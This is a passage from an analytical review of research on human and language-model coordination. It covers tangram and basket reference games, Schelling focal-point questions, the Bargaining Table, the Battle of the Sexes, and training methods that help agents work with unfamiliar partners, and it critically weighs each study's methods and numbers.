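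Besides correcting length, the prompt brought the mix of descriptions much closer to the human one, with 53% analogies and 12% geometric descriptions. Players also now kept successful descriptions more than failed ones. These differences had all looked like possible causes of the failure, but a large gap in accuracy remained without them.

Two copies of GPT-5 with the new prompt reached high accuracy and high overlap using short descriptions. The researchers had tuned the prompt on exactly this kind of game, which makes the result a little less impressive, but it still shows that GPT-5 can use short names with a partner that interprets them the same way.

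Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need a shared "interpretative stance", meaning similar ways of seeing the figures. This is plausible, since "leaping dancer" is useless to a partner who sees a dancer in some other figure. But the prompt may also have led GPT-5 to drop details that its partner still needed. It instructed GPT-5 to shorten its descriptions as the game progressed, whether or not the person had understood them, whereas Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's directors shortened a description after the matcher had accepted it. A version that let GPT-5 shorten a description only after a correct choice would help to separate the two explanations.

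The prompt also made GPT-5 harder to recognise as a machine. Its partners took it for a person 59% of the time, which is no different from guessing, while people with human partners took them for human 84% of the time. Although people could not tell that the "Humanlike" GPT-5 was a machine, they still rated it below a human partner on every question about how helpful and adaptable it was.

### Twelve baskets and free conversation

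The matchers in that study couldn't ask questions, although questions had helped a great deal in the 1986 study. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) let pairs converse freely by text. (An LVLM, or large vision language model, is a language model that also takes images.) The director described 12 baskets in order, and the matcher had to put the same baskets in that order. The matcher also had extra baskets, four according to the main text and six according to the appendix. Each pair played four rounds in the same roles, with the same baskets in a new order each time.

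The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off so that it would answer quickly. They tested all four combinations of roles, with 89 pairs in total.

| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 points (not significant) |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points |
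| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points |

Human pairs behaved much as pairs did in 1986. Their accuracy passed 90% by the fourth round, and they used fewer words and turns. They also referred directly to their shared history. For example, one pair called a difficult basket "the one we worked hard on last time".

#### When the person directs

Pairs with a human director and a model matcher needed far more words and turns than human pairs did. Directors used about 100 more descriptive words per round with a model matcher than with a human one, which accounts for only part of the difference. Much of the rest was probably confirmation. Human matchers usually answered "got it" or "done", while GPT-5.2 typically repeated the description and often asked the director to confirm another detail.

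One human director adapted to GPT-5.2's wording, but the model kept adding details to a name that already worked. The director first described a basket as a rabbit looking into the camera. GPT-5.2 found it, then asked if it had little feet and a pink nose. In the next round the director called it the front-facing rabbit with red eyes, and GPT-5.2 asked about the feet again. By the fourth round the director was calling it "the front facing rabbit with feet". GPT-5.2 confirmed the basket but mentioned the red eyes again.

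#### When the model directs

With a model directing and a person matching, accuracy fell by 15.3 points per round, or about 46 points over the game. In one game, the matcher couldn't tell two similar baskets apart and found the right one in the first two rounds only by asking for more detail, including several questions in the second. In the third round, GPT-5.2 should have described that basket again but instead described one shaped like a cat's head. In the fourth, it described a basket the matcher had already placed, and when the matcher pointed this out, it replied that the placement was correct.

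This matcher understood the description of the cat, but the director had described the wrong basket. Zeng and colleagues say that from the second round onwards, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. The pair would lose the point even if both players used every word in the same way, so this kind of mistake isn't a failure of convention.

Wrong-order errors may also distort the evidence on wording. Lexical overlap in these pairs dropped in the third and fourth rounds, which Zeng and colleagues take as a sign that the model kept introducing new words. But if the model describes a cat when the target is a bucket-shaped basket, the description will share few words with the last one for that target. The researchers don't report how many errors came from the wrong order. Their transcripts are public, so someone could remove those descriptions and recalculate both scores.

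Accuracy fell three times as fast with a human matcher as with a model matcher, even though the director was the same model with the same prompt. A model matcher typically stated which basket it had put in which position, and these tedious confirmations may have helped the director keep track. A person who just wrote "done" gave the director no such reminder. Some people also stopped asking questions once they realised their partner wasn't good at answering them.

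#### How people rated their partners

After the game, participants rated their partners from 1 to 5, and judged from 0 to 100 how human the partner seemed.

| Average rating | Directors with a person | Directors with GPT-5.2 | Matchers with a person | Matchers with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 4.69 | 2.59 | 4.81 | 2.76 |
| Helpfulness | 4.25 | 2.86 | 4.88 | 2.59 |
| Understanding | 4.53 | 2.55 | 4.63 | 3.18 |
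| Adaptability | 4.63 | 2.68 | 4.69 | 2.71 |
| Improvement in collaboration | 4.47 | 2.77 | 4.88 | 2.12 |
| Human-likeness (0 to 100) | 73.5 | 11.4 | 81.0 | 14.1 |

People whose pairs got worse gave the lowest rating, 2.12 out of 5 for improvement. These ratings agree with the accuracy scores, unlike the usefulness ratings for the Codenames assistants' hints, which tone seems to have influenced.

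### Why did AI pairs improve in one study and decline in the other?

Mixed pairs did worse than human pairs in both studies, but the results for AI pairs conflict. Two copies of GPT-5 rose from 56% to 99% in Jones and colleagues' games, while two copies of GPT-5.2 fell from 92% to 77% in Zeng and colleagues' games. The studies differed in several ways, and a third study helps to weigh their conflicting results. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies describing coloured tangrams to each other with recordings of 42 human pairs.

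| | Jones and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and reasoning | GPT-5, low | GPT-5.2, none | GPT-5, high |
| Items | 10 tangrams | 12 baskets | 20 coloured tangrams |
| Roles | Alternate every round | Fixed | Swap after each success |
| Conversation | One description per round | Free | Free |
| Feedback | After each choice | After each round of 12 | After each choice |
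| Accuracy of AI pairs | 56% to 99% | 92% to 77% | 95% overall, lower in late rounds |
| Did AI pairs shorten their descriptions? | Hardly | No | No |

GPT-5 struggled with the tangrams at first, so it had a lot of room to improve. The GPT-5.2 pairs had less room because they already scored 92% on the baskets in the first round. That can explain why they didn't improve as Jones and colleagues' pairs did, but not why their scores fell.

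Feedback probably explains much of the rise. In Jones and colleagues' study, players learned the right answer after every choice, which gave them a correct example for each figure within the first ten rounds. In Zeng and colleagues' study, players saw their score only after they had placed all 12 baskets, so a matcher could misunderstand a description and place the wrong basket without knowing it.

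The errors in item order probably explain part of the fall. They couldn't happen in Jones and colleagues' game, where the director saw one marked figure at a time. In the basket game, the director had to keep its place in a list. GPT-5.2's input also included the whole earlier conversation, which might contain a "basket 3" from each previous round, usually a different basket each time. The order errors appeared only after the first round, when there were earlier lists to confuse with the current one.

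Alternating roles seems less important. It lets each player hear the other's preferred names, which should help when the players start with different names, but two copies of a model already describe things in much the same way. Wang and colleagues' pairs also swapped roles, and they didn't shorten their descriptions either.

#### The prompts in the basket game

The prompts in Zeng and colleagues' study could have discouraged the model from reusing names. At the start of a round, the researchers told the director that "Previous round feedback shows DIFFERENT baskets", although the same 12 baskets appeared in every round, in a new order. They also gave the matcher a template for every reply that included a space for a question, to be filled with a request for confirmation if nothing was unclear. This template may have caused some of the needless questions.

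The researchers also tried a simpler prompt that left out the communication rules and the instructions for step-by-step reasoning. Conversations dropped from about 1,400 words per round to between 900 and 1,200, but accuracy still fell from 100% to 75%, so those parts of the prompt don't seem to have caused the decline. They apparently kept the part that contained the sentence about different baskets.

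#### Other settings and other models

Zeng and colleagues also ran small follow-ups with more reasoning and with models from other companies. They ran each version only once or twice, so one misplaced basket can change a score by 8.3 percentage points. The table gives the percentage of baskets placed correctly. The director presumably comes first in each pair, as elsewhere in the study.

| Director and matcher | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
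|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with itself, no reasoning (18 pairs) | 92.2 | 90.1 | 84.4 | 76.6 |
| GPT-5.2 with itself, low reasoning | 100.0 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.2 with itself, medium reasoning | 91.7 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.2 with itself, high reasoning | 91.7 | 91.7 | 83.3 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7 | 70.8 | 75.0 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 50.0 |
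| GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.0 | 41.7 | 50.0 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 62.5 |

Zeng and colleagues see no evidence of common ground in the games with reasoning, because accuracy didn't rise steadily. But a pair that places 11 or 12 of the 12 baskets correctly in the first round has little room to improve. The decline also largely disappeared in these games. With any amount of reasoning, the pairs placed at least 11 baskets correctly in the last round, compared with an average of about nine without it. There were too few games to be sure, but they suggest that turning reasoning off contributed a lot to the decline. If so, the sharp decline under a model director might also be smaller with reasoning on, which nobody has tested with human matchers.

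Reasoning did little to shorten the conversations overall. At the high setting, descriptive words fell by half, from 663 to 327 per round, but total words fell only from 1,981 to 1,809.

The pairs of different models did worse than pairs of GPT-5.2 copies. In Decrypto and Codenames, by contrast, changing partners made little difference to language models. The pairs that included Claude Opus 4.5 scored so low that different word use alone seems unlikely to explain it. A pair that places one basket out of 12 correctly may have lost track of the order.

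### Do AI pairs agree on names, or just use the same words?

High lexical overlap could mean that two copies of a model have settled on names together, or that any copy would describe the item in those words. To tell these apart, Wang and colleagues created artificial pairs by matching a round from one real pair with a round from another pair about the same item, at a similar point in the game. Both sides of an artificial pair had described the item before, but not to each other. If real partners share more words than artificial ones, the extra overlap must come from their history together.

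In real human pairs, about one turn in five contained wording that the partners shared, and the odds of this were almost seven times as high as in artificial pairs. About 98% of GPT-5's turns contained shared wording, whether the pair was real or artificial. One human name for a figure was "the batman", while GPT-5 wrote descriptions such as "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch".

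Wang and colleagues conclude that the models coordinated without conceptual pacts. Their measure can't fully support this, because it counts any turn with at least one shared expression. GPT-5's turns were about eight times as long as people's, so nearly every turn would count, and a score of 98% leaves little room for real pairs to do better. When the researchers instead measured how much shared wording the pairs used, real AI pairs scored slightly higher in the middle of the game. The models also had few chances to form pacts, since they described each item 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people.

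The drop in accuracy in late rounds is also hard to interpret. The failure rate rose from 3.7% in the first 20 rounds to 8.2% in later ones, but the failed rounds probably failed because a model broke the rules, rather than because a matcher misunderstood a description. A success rate of 95.03% in 905 rounds means 45 failures, exactly one for each of the 45 pairs. The researchers ended a game as soon as the director revealed the hidden label that the matcher was supposed to find, so each pair's failed round was probably the one that ended its game. Failed rounds were also unusually long, so the director may have revealed the label when it was struggling to explain.

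In the main games of the three studies, AI pairs hardly shortened their descriptions unless a prompt told them to. GPT-5.2 used fewer descriptive words in the second round when it directed a person, but the number then stopped falling. Speaking takes people time and effort, while a model has no such reason to be brief unless its training gives it one, as in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025). Long descriptions can still work well, and two copies of GPT-5 got almost perfect scores with 56 words per figure. Length becomes a problem when the partner is a person, who has to read it all and would rather use a short name like "the ice skater".

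Wang and colleagues' method would be a good test for mixed pairs, which they didn't include. If GPT-5's descriptions for one person fit another person's names equally well, GPT-5 isn't adapting to either person. The same comparison would show how far each person had moved towards GPT-5's wording, as the director with the rabbit basket did.

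## Can people and models match choices without exchanging messages?

A director whose description fails can try another one. In a silent matching game, each player usually gets only one choice.

Suppose two people win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100. If both chose at random, they would match once in 100 tries on average. People match much more often because many of them choose 1, 50 or 100. Schelling called such choices focal points. They stand out even though the payoffs don't favour them.

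### Pick, guess, coordinate

People might also choose the same option simply because they all like it. To separate liking from coordination, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, gave about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham multiple-choice questions with three different instructions:

- "Pick": choose any option.
- "Guess": guess which option another person, paired with you at random, will choose.
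- "Coordinate": choose the same option as a partner who is also trying to match you.

One Nottingham question had five options: Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People's answers were spread over all five when they just picked, but most chose Saturday night when they had to guess or coordinate.

The coordination index measures this kind of agreement. It is the probability that two players drawn at random from a group chose the same option:

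CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

n is the number of players and mⱼ is the number who chose option j. If ten players split 6, 3 and 1 over three options, the sum is 6×5 + 3×2 + 1×0 = 36. Dividing by 10×9 = 90 gives 0.40, so two players picked at random match 40% of the time.

Matching is easier when there are fewer options, so researchers often normalise the index by multiplying it by the number of options. This gives 3 × 0.40 = 1.2 in the example. Random choice would produce a normalised index of 1 on average, and the maximum is the number of options.

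In Amsterdam, people's average normalised index was 1.12 for "pick", 1.27 for "guess" and 1.85 for "coordinate". In Nottingham, where the questions were different, the averages were 1.20, 1.98 and 2.18.

Two theories of how people find focal points could help explain these results. In cognitive hierarchy theory, players share beliefs about which option others would favour without thinking, and choose accordingly. If so, "guess" and "coordinate" should produce similar answers, as they roughly did in Nottingham. In team reasoning, players ask which choice would work best for the pair if both reasoned the same way. This can lead them to an option that nobody particularly likes, which would explain the jump between "guess" and "coordinate" in Amsterdam. Bardsley and colleagues found strong support for team reasoning in one experiment and support for cognitive hierarchy theory in the other.

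In *Focal points revisited*, Bardsley and Ule (2017) tested the simpler explanation that people choose the best reply to a partner who picks at random. In the lever game, such a player would avoid the odd lever because it has a lower payoff. Their results didn't fit this explanation.

### Two groups can agree internally and still not match

A high index shows that the members of a group would match each other, but not that they would match members of another group. Suppose 80% of people choose A and 20% choose B, while models do the reverse. Two people match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, and so do two models. A person and a model match with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%, which is below the 50% they would get by each tossing a coin.

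Any study that compares the two groups' indices can therefore miss cases where people and models never match each other's choices. The indices would be the same even if people always chose A and models always chose B.

### Language models on the same questions

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* put the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 models. The main analysis combines seven openly available models: three Llama, two Qwen, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three different orders.

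Together, the seven models agreed more than people did when told to pick. This is not very impressive, because people have different tastes, while a model asked the same question 90 times often repeats its answer. When told to guess or coordinate, the models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

Models from a single family did better. The table gives their average normalised indices.

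| Players | Amsterdam: guess | Amsterdam: coordinate | Nottingham: guess | Nottingham: coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.27 | 1.85 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Three Llama models | 1.79 | 2.24 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Two Qwen models | 1.82 | 1.92 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

According to the study's text, people still did better than models from a single family on the Nottingham questions, but in these numbers the Llama models did slightly better than people. The poor result for all seven models together therefore probably reflects disagreement between families, which is a cross-play gap among the models.

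#### What did each side choose?

Three questions produced the largest differences in Nottingham. On the question about days, the models split between two answers. Another question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Most people who were trying to match chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option came first. Choosing the first option would be a good strategy if both players saw the list in the same order, but the researchers shuffled it.

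The third offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as a prize. People overwhelmingly chose money. Their index was 4.33 out of a possible 5, which means about 87% of pairs would match. The models most often chose chocolate, and their index was 2.71.

Models sometimes based their choices on features that few people would notice. When asked to choose among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list. People who had to guess mostly chose 2000.

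The researchers also tried a "saliency" prompt, which recommended the option most different from the others. On the question about places, the models then chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. The models' index under "coordinate" was 2.86, almost the same as the human index of 2.88, but the two groups favoured different places. On the prize question, the same prompt led the models to choose "win nothing". Both choices are logical, but they would rarely match a person's.

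### The "culture" prompt

A prompt about culture worked better. For the Nottingham questions, it told the model that its partner was human, that they were both from Nottingham, and that the model should consider what a person from there would like. The seven models' index rose to the human level or above in both cities. On the question about days, they now chose Saturday night nearly every time.

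This prompt told the model that its partner was human and also added advice about culture, whereas the plain "guess" and "coordinate" prompts had described the partner as "another LLM". Under the plain prompts, a model that chose the first option because it expected another model to do the same may have been following the prompt correctly. A version that said only that the partner was human would show how much the advice about culture added.

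The prompt could also mislead the model. With high reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest, a local football club, won the English league that year. It also chose red from a list of colours because that is the club's colour. The researchers call this overthinking, though the prompt had asked for local knowledge.

#### Would a person and a model match?

To measure agreement between people and GPT-oss-120B, the researchers pooled the two groups' choices and calculated the index for the pool. Under "coordinate", the pooled index with the plain prompt was 0.54 below the human index in Amsterdam and 0.87 below it in Nottingham. With the "culture" prompt, it was 0.09 below in Amsterdam and 0.49 below in Nottingham.

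Pooling human and model answers makes the mismatch look smaller than it is. If half the answers come from people and half from the model, only half of random pairs are mixed. A quarter contain two human answers and a quarter contain two model answers, so matches between the model's own answers raise the score. In the 80/20 example, the pooled match rate would be 50%, although mixed pairs match only 32% of the time.

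We can roughly remove this effect by assuming that GPT-oss-120B agreed with itself about as much as the Llama and Qwen models agreed within their families. The last two columns below are estimates made this way.

| City | Two people | Pool, plain prompt | Pool, "culture" prompt | Person and model, plain | Person and model, "culture" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.85 | 1.31 | 1.76 | about 0.7 | about 1.2 |
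| Nottingham | 2.18 | 1.31 | 1.69 | about 0.4 | about 1.0 |

By these estimates, the "culture" prompt raised matching between people and the model from below chance to about chance or slightly above. The exact values are uncertain because each pool was a sample of only 50 choices. But even if GPT-oss-120B's answers had been spread evenly over the options, the plain-prompt figure for Nottingham could be at most about 1.0. So the abstract's claim that simple prompts substantially improve coordination between people and models is probably right, but a person and a model would still do much worse than two people.

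No person played a model live in this study. The researchers combined the models' answers with human answers from the 2010 experiment. The lack of live play matters less here than in the Decrypto replay, because a player in a silent one-shot game has nothing to react to. However, the people in the original experiment were trying to match other people. If they had been trying to match a language model, some might have chosen the first option instead of Saturday night.

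#### More reasoning didn't help

In the lever game, a player can find the right choice by thinking about the problem from both players' sides. But raising GPT-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to medium to high did not clearly help it find more focal points, and it sometimes did worse. Its written reasoning often became more elaborate but still ended with an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first option.

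Reasoning can help players rule out an option that neither would choose, but they can't use it to work out that people think of Florida before Nevada. A player who searches longer may also find more features that make an option unique, such as being the only prime number, and each one is another chance to choose differently from a partner who stopped at the obvious feature.

### The Bargaining Table

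In the games so far, the players wanted the same thing. In the Bargaining Table, they also compete. Two players, blue and orange, each have a square on a 9×9 board, with several discs of different values scattered around it. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to either blue or orange. If both assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of its value.

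One board has discs worth 12 points in total. Assigning each disc to the nearer player gives 6 points to each, so distance can serve as a focal point. If both players claim every disc, they disagree about all of them and each loses 2.4 points. If one claims every disc while the other goes by distance, the first player gets 6 − 1.2 = 4.8 points and the other loses 1.2.

The human data again came from an earlier experiment, in which 93 university students played the game in 2020. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* combined their recorded choices with those of GPT-oss and several simple strategies. The table shows total payoffs across the games.

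| Blue player | Blue's payoff | Payoff of the human orange player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| Claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |
| Program trained on human play | 36.1 | 16.0 | 52.1 |
| Assigns each disc to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| Language model | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |

With the language model as blue, both sides earned more than when two people played together. The simple distance rule earned both sides even more, so the result shows that the model mostly found the obvious division, not that it worked out anything subtle about its partner. The greedy strategy earned the most for itself because it exploited people who had conceded some of the discs.

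Model size mattered here, mainly for the human players' payoffs. With the plain prompt, people earned an average of 18.8 when paired with GPT-oss-20B and 32.0 with GPT-oss-120B, while the models earned about 28.5 in both cases. More reasoning again brought no consistent gain.

The results are probably better with the board because both players can see which square is closer to a disc, whereas they can't see how popular Florida is.

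### Taking turns

When a game repeats, players can learn from each other's moves even if they can't talk. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 and four other models of its time on many two-player games with two options. The models did well when they could simply pursue their own interests, but less well when they had to coordinate with a player who preferred a different outcome.

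The researchers looked closely at the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players each choose football or ballet. If both choose football, the football fan gets 10 points and the partner gets 7. If both choose ballet, the payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. People who play repeatedly often alternate between football and ballet, which earns each player 85 points over ten rounds.

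When GPT-4 was paired with a simple program that alternated between the two options, it chose its own favourite in every round, so their choices matched only half the time. Changing the names of the options, the payoffs or the story didn't get GPT-4 to take turns.

GPT-4 nevertheless identified the pattern. When the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move, its predictions were correct from the fifth round onwards, or from the third when it predicted in the role of an outside observer. Like Llama 2 70B in rock, paper, scissors, it failed to act on its predictions.

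The researchers then had GPT-4 predict its partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought. With this method, GPT-4 began to alternate in the fifth round. The payoffs below follow from the moves they report.

| GPT-4 with the alternating program | Rounds matched | GPT-4's points | Program's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 5 of 10 | 50 | 35 |
| Predicts first | 8 of 10 | 71 | 65 |
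| Perfect turn-taking | 10 of 10 | 85 | 85 |

By sticking to its choice, the plain version of GPT-4 therefore lowered its own score as well as its partner's. But predicting first did not always lead to turn-taking. When two copies of GPT-4 played with the new prompt, both chose the first player's favourite in all ten rounds, so the first player earned 100 points and the second earned 70.

#### With human partners

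This study included live play, unlike the studies of focal points and bargaining. Akata and colleagues recruited 195 people to play ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. Everyone played against GPT-4, using either the plain prompt or the one that made it predict its partner's move first. The participants knew only that their partner might be a person or an artificial agent.

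In the Battle of the Sexes, people matched GPT-4 more often and scored higher when it predicted their choice before making its own (p < 0.001 for both). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players cooperated slightly more often, but people's scores didn't change significantly. People were also more likely to think that the version that predicted first was human.

The higher scores could mean that the pairs took turns, or that GPT-4 gave in more often. We also can't tell how the better version compares with a human partner, because the study had no human pairs.

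GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models may not need to be asked to predict their partner's move first. R1-Distill, a small model trained to reason, already lost few points in this game when Riemer and colleagues tested it. Predicting first also works only when the partner's earlier moves reveal a pattern. A single round of the Nottingham questions has no earlier moves, so a model needs prior information about what people would choose.

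## What reduces the mismatch between human and model conventions?

Changing the prompt helps a little. The "Humanlike" prompt shortened GPT-5's descriptions, and the "culture" prompt moved models' choices closer to people's, but with either prompt, human-model pairs still did much worse than human pairs. Other remedies change how a player learns, or let it work out during the game what kind of partner it has. Researchers have tested only a few of these other remedies with people, so much of the evidence comes from games with other programs.

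### Removing arbitrary conventions from training

Hu and colleagues designed Other-Play to stop agents from learning codes that work only with their training partner. It relies on symmetries, which are ways of relabelling a game without changing its rules, information or rewards.

Self-play looks for the pair of strategies with the highest J(π₁, π₂), the average score when one player uses strategy π₁ and the other uses π₂. Other-Play looks for the pair with the highest average of

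J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where φ is a relabelling drawn at random from all the game's symmetries. The agent still trains with its own copy, but it can't rely on the copy to attach the same labels to things.

The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, because swapping red and blue on every card and in every hint doesn't affect the game. The colours can be rearranged in 5! = 120 ways. In each training game, Hu and colleagues gave the two players independently chosen arrangements, so a card that looked blue to one might look green to the other.

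When the partner is equally likely to see a hint as any of the five colours, a code such as "blue means play your leftmost card" fails four times out of five. A hint used only to show that certain cards share a colour works however the colours are swapped.

The table shows average scores out of 25 for agents from twelve training runs of each kind. "Card prediction" is an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether its cards are playable.

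| Training method | With training partner | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play greatly improved scores with unfamiliar partners, with almost no loss in self-play. Card prediction alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone, probably because it makes agents more likely to act on their information about the cards instead of on a private code.

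Shuffling the colours doesn't remove every private code. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling doesn't affect this code because the meaning is the same for every colour. Off-belief learning, a later method, addresses such codes by training agents to take hints literally.

#### The test with people

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a published self-play agent, in random order and without being told anything about either. To reduce the effect of lucky cards, the researchers used each shuffled deck for two games, one with each agent, played by different people.

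People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives, which ends the game early, in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, lower on three, and the same on two (p = 0.004).

This is good evidence that the Other-Play agent was the better partner, but the two agents were trained in different set-ups, so Other-Play may not explain the whole difference. People also scored about six points less with it than similar agents scored with each other, and the study had no human pairs for comparison. A hand-written program from 2017, designed to play well with people, averaged about 15 points with them. Other-Play roughly matched that score without using any human games or hand-written strategy.

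### Why doesn't the same trick work with words?

Hanabi's colours have no meaning beyond the game's rules, but the words in a tangram game already mean something to both players. If a director swapped "ice skater" and "monk" throughout the game, the matcher would look for a monk and choose the wrong figure. Even "ice skater" and "ballerina", which different directors used for the same figure, aren't fully interchangeable, since one may fit another figure in the set better.

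Some games do contain exact symmetries. In Decrypto, renumbering the four keywords wouldn't change the game, but players don't fail because of the numbers. In the light-switch game, swapping "on" and "off" leaves the payoffs unchanged, and this symmetry is more useful. An agent trained with Other-Play should find that signalling with the light earns nothing on average, and remove the wall instead.

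Ignoring labels can also discard useful information. If one of the ten levers were red, shuffling the colours in training would teach an agent to ignore colour, although a human partner would probably pull the red lever. An agent that talks with people should keep the associations it shares with them and drop only the rest, but it can't use symmetry to tell which ones are shared.

### Training with varied partners

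The most direct way to reduce the mismatch is to train the agent with a model of human play, as Carroll and colleagues did in Overcooked, but that requires recorded human games. Many researchers instead generate a population of different artificial partners, so that the agent can't depend on the habits of one. *Fictitious Co-Play*, for example, trains an agent with partners at different stages of learning, according to the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026). *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* also varies the environments, both when creating the partners and when training the agent with them.

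Training with a large population of partners doesn't help if none of them behaves as the new partner will. In the lever game, self-play agents from different runs pull different levers, but none pulls the one that gives a reward of 0.9. An agent trained with a thousand of them would never learn to pull it either. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues tried training with a population and two methods based on reasoning about a partner's reasoning. None of the three produced agents that played well with unfamiliar partners.

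Recent work tries to choose the variety of training partners more carefully. In *PopGen* (2026), a language model describes different ways of playing in plain English, and language models then turn the descriptions into programs that play. Training with these programs improved an agent's cooperation with new partners. The method might produce differences that people would recognise, such as two distinct strategies, whereas a numerical measure of variety might reward small differences in movement. But the language model could be wrong about how people play, and only a test with people would show this.

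*ConventionPlay* (2026) also varies how adaptable the partners are. Agents in the first group each know one convention, while those in the second can follow several but not all of them. The final agent trains with both groups, so it has to find out whether its partner can switch conventions.

With partners that stuck to one convention, the *ConventionPlay* agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods. It did better with adaptable partners, because the other agents often settled for the first convention that worked, even when the partner could have followed a more valuable one. The *ConventionPlay* agent kept signalling the better convention for longer before adopting its partner's convention. This persistence could be useful with people, who adapt more readily than most programs, but it could also annoy a person who prefers the current convention. The partners in these tests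 were other trained agents, and the *ConventionPlay* agent was not a language model.

### Teaching language models to shorten their descriptions

A different problem appeared in the repeated reference games, where GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had many words in common with their human partners but hardly shortened their descriptions as the game went on. Two groups have trained smaller models to shorten theirs, one with examples of human conversation and the other with simulated games.

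#### Learning from television scripts

Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, gave finished language models some further training on dialogue from 2,000 television scripts. They used a program to find places where a character first mentions something with a long phrase and later refers to it with a shorter one. From these they built two kinds of training pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected text:

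- For a later mention, the preferred text used the short phrase from the script, and the rejected text repeated the long one.
- For a first mention, the preferred text used the long phrase, and the rejected text used the short one too early.

There were 11,106 pairs of the first kind and 10,135 of the second. The second kind matters because a partner can't understand "the ice skater" before the two players have agreed which figure it means. The researchers also taught the models to write a special marker before each later mention to keep the two cases apart. They then trained the models to make the preferred texts more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

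The models' test was a reference game with words instead of pictures. The speaker describes one of four related household items without using its name or any part of it, and the listener picks the item. For "dustpan", the speaker can say "the flat, rectangular thing with the handle that you sweep into" but not "the pan". Each item comes up six times.

| Speaker | Characters per description, first round | Last round |
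|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B after training | 42.1 | 31.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 48.4 | 41.6 |
| People | – | 17.3 |

The trained models shortened their descriptions by 26% and 14%, kept more of the same words, and became more accurate as the game went on. Without this training, models often wrote longer descriptions over time. People still finished with much shorter descriptions.

The models and people shortened their descriptions in partly different ways. In a sample of 30 games, people simply dropped a phrase in 66% of cases and Gemma in 62%, but Gemma switched to a new feature more often, in 26% of cases compared with 15% for people. For example, a speaker might first describe a hammer as a tool for fixing things around the house and later as a tool for building things. Such a switch can save words, but the listener has to work out the reference again.

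GPT-4o-mini played the listener in these games. Hua and colleagues argue that it performs similarly to human listeners, but that may not hold for descriptions that depend on how a particular listener understood earlier ones. The human speakers in the comparison also played with a language model as listener. The researchers excluded the 35.5% of speakers who kept changing their descriptions, because they suspected these players had misread the instructions. The comparison therefore makes human speakers look more consistent than the full group was.

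The training carried over to a second task, in which models completed an assistant's replies about subjects such as social security. A GPT-4o judge compared the trained Gemma's later mentions with the original's in 481 cases. It found the trained model's more concise in 121 cases and less concise in 45, with most of the rest tied. This is encouraging because the models had trained on neither task. But the judge rated only conciseness, so we don't know whether a reader would have understood the shorter phrases.

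This training does not teach a model to return to a longer description when the listener seems confused, which a speaker needs to do when a short name fails. Hua and colleagues leave teaching this skill to future work.

#### Learning from success and cost

In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues had a speaker model and a listener model play simulated games with four pictures, each of which came up five times. On every turn the speaker wrote four descriptions of the target, and the listener guessed from each. The researchers then trained the speaker to prefer the shortest description that led to a correct guess to every longer or unsuccessful one.

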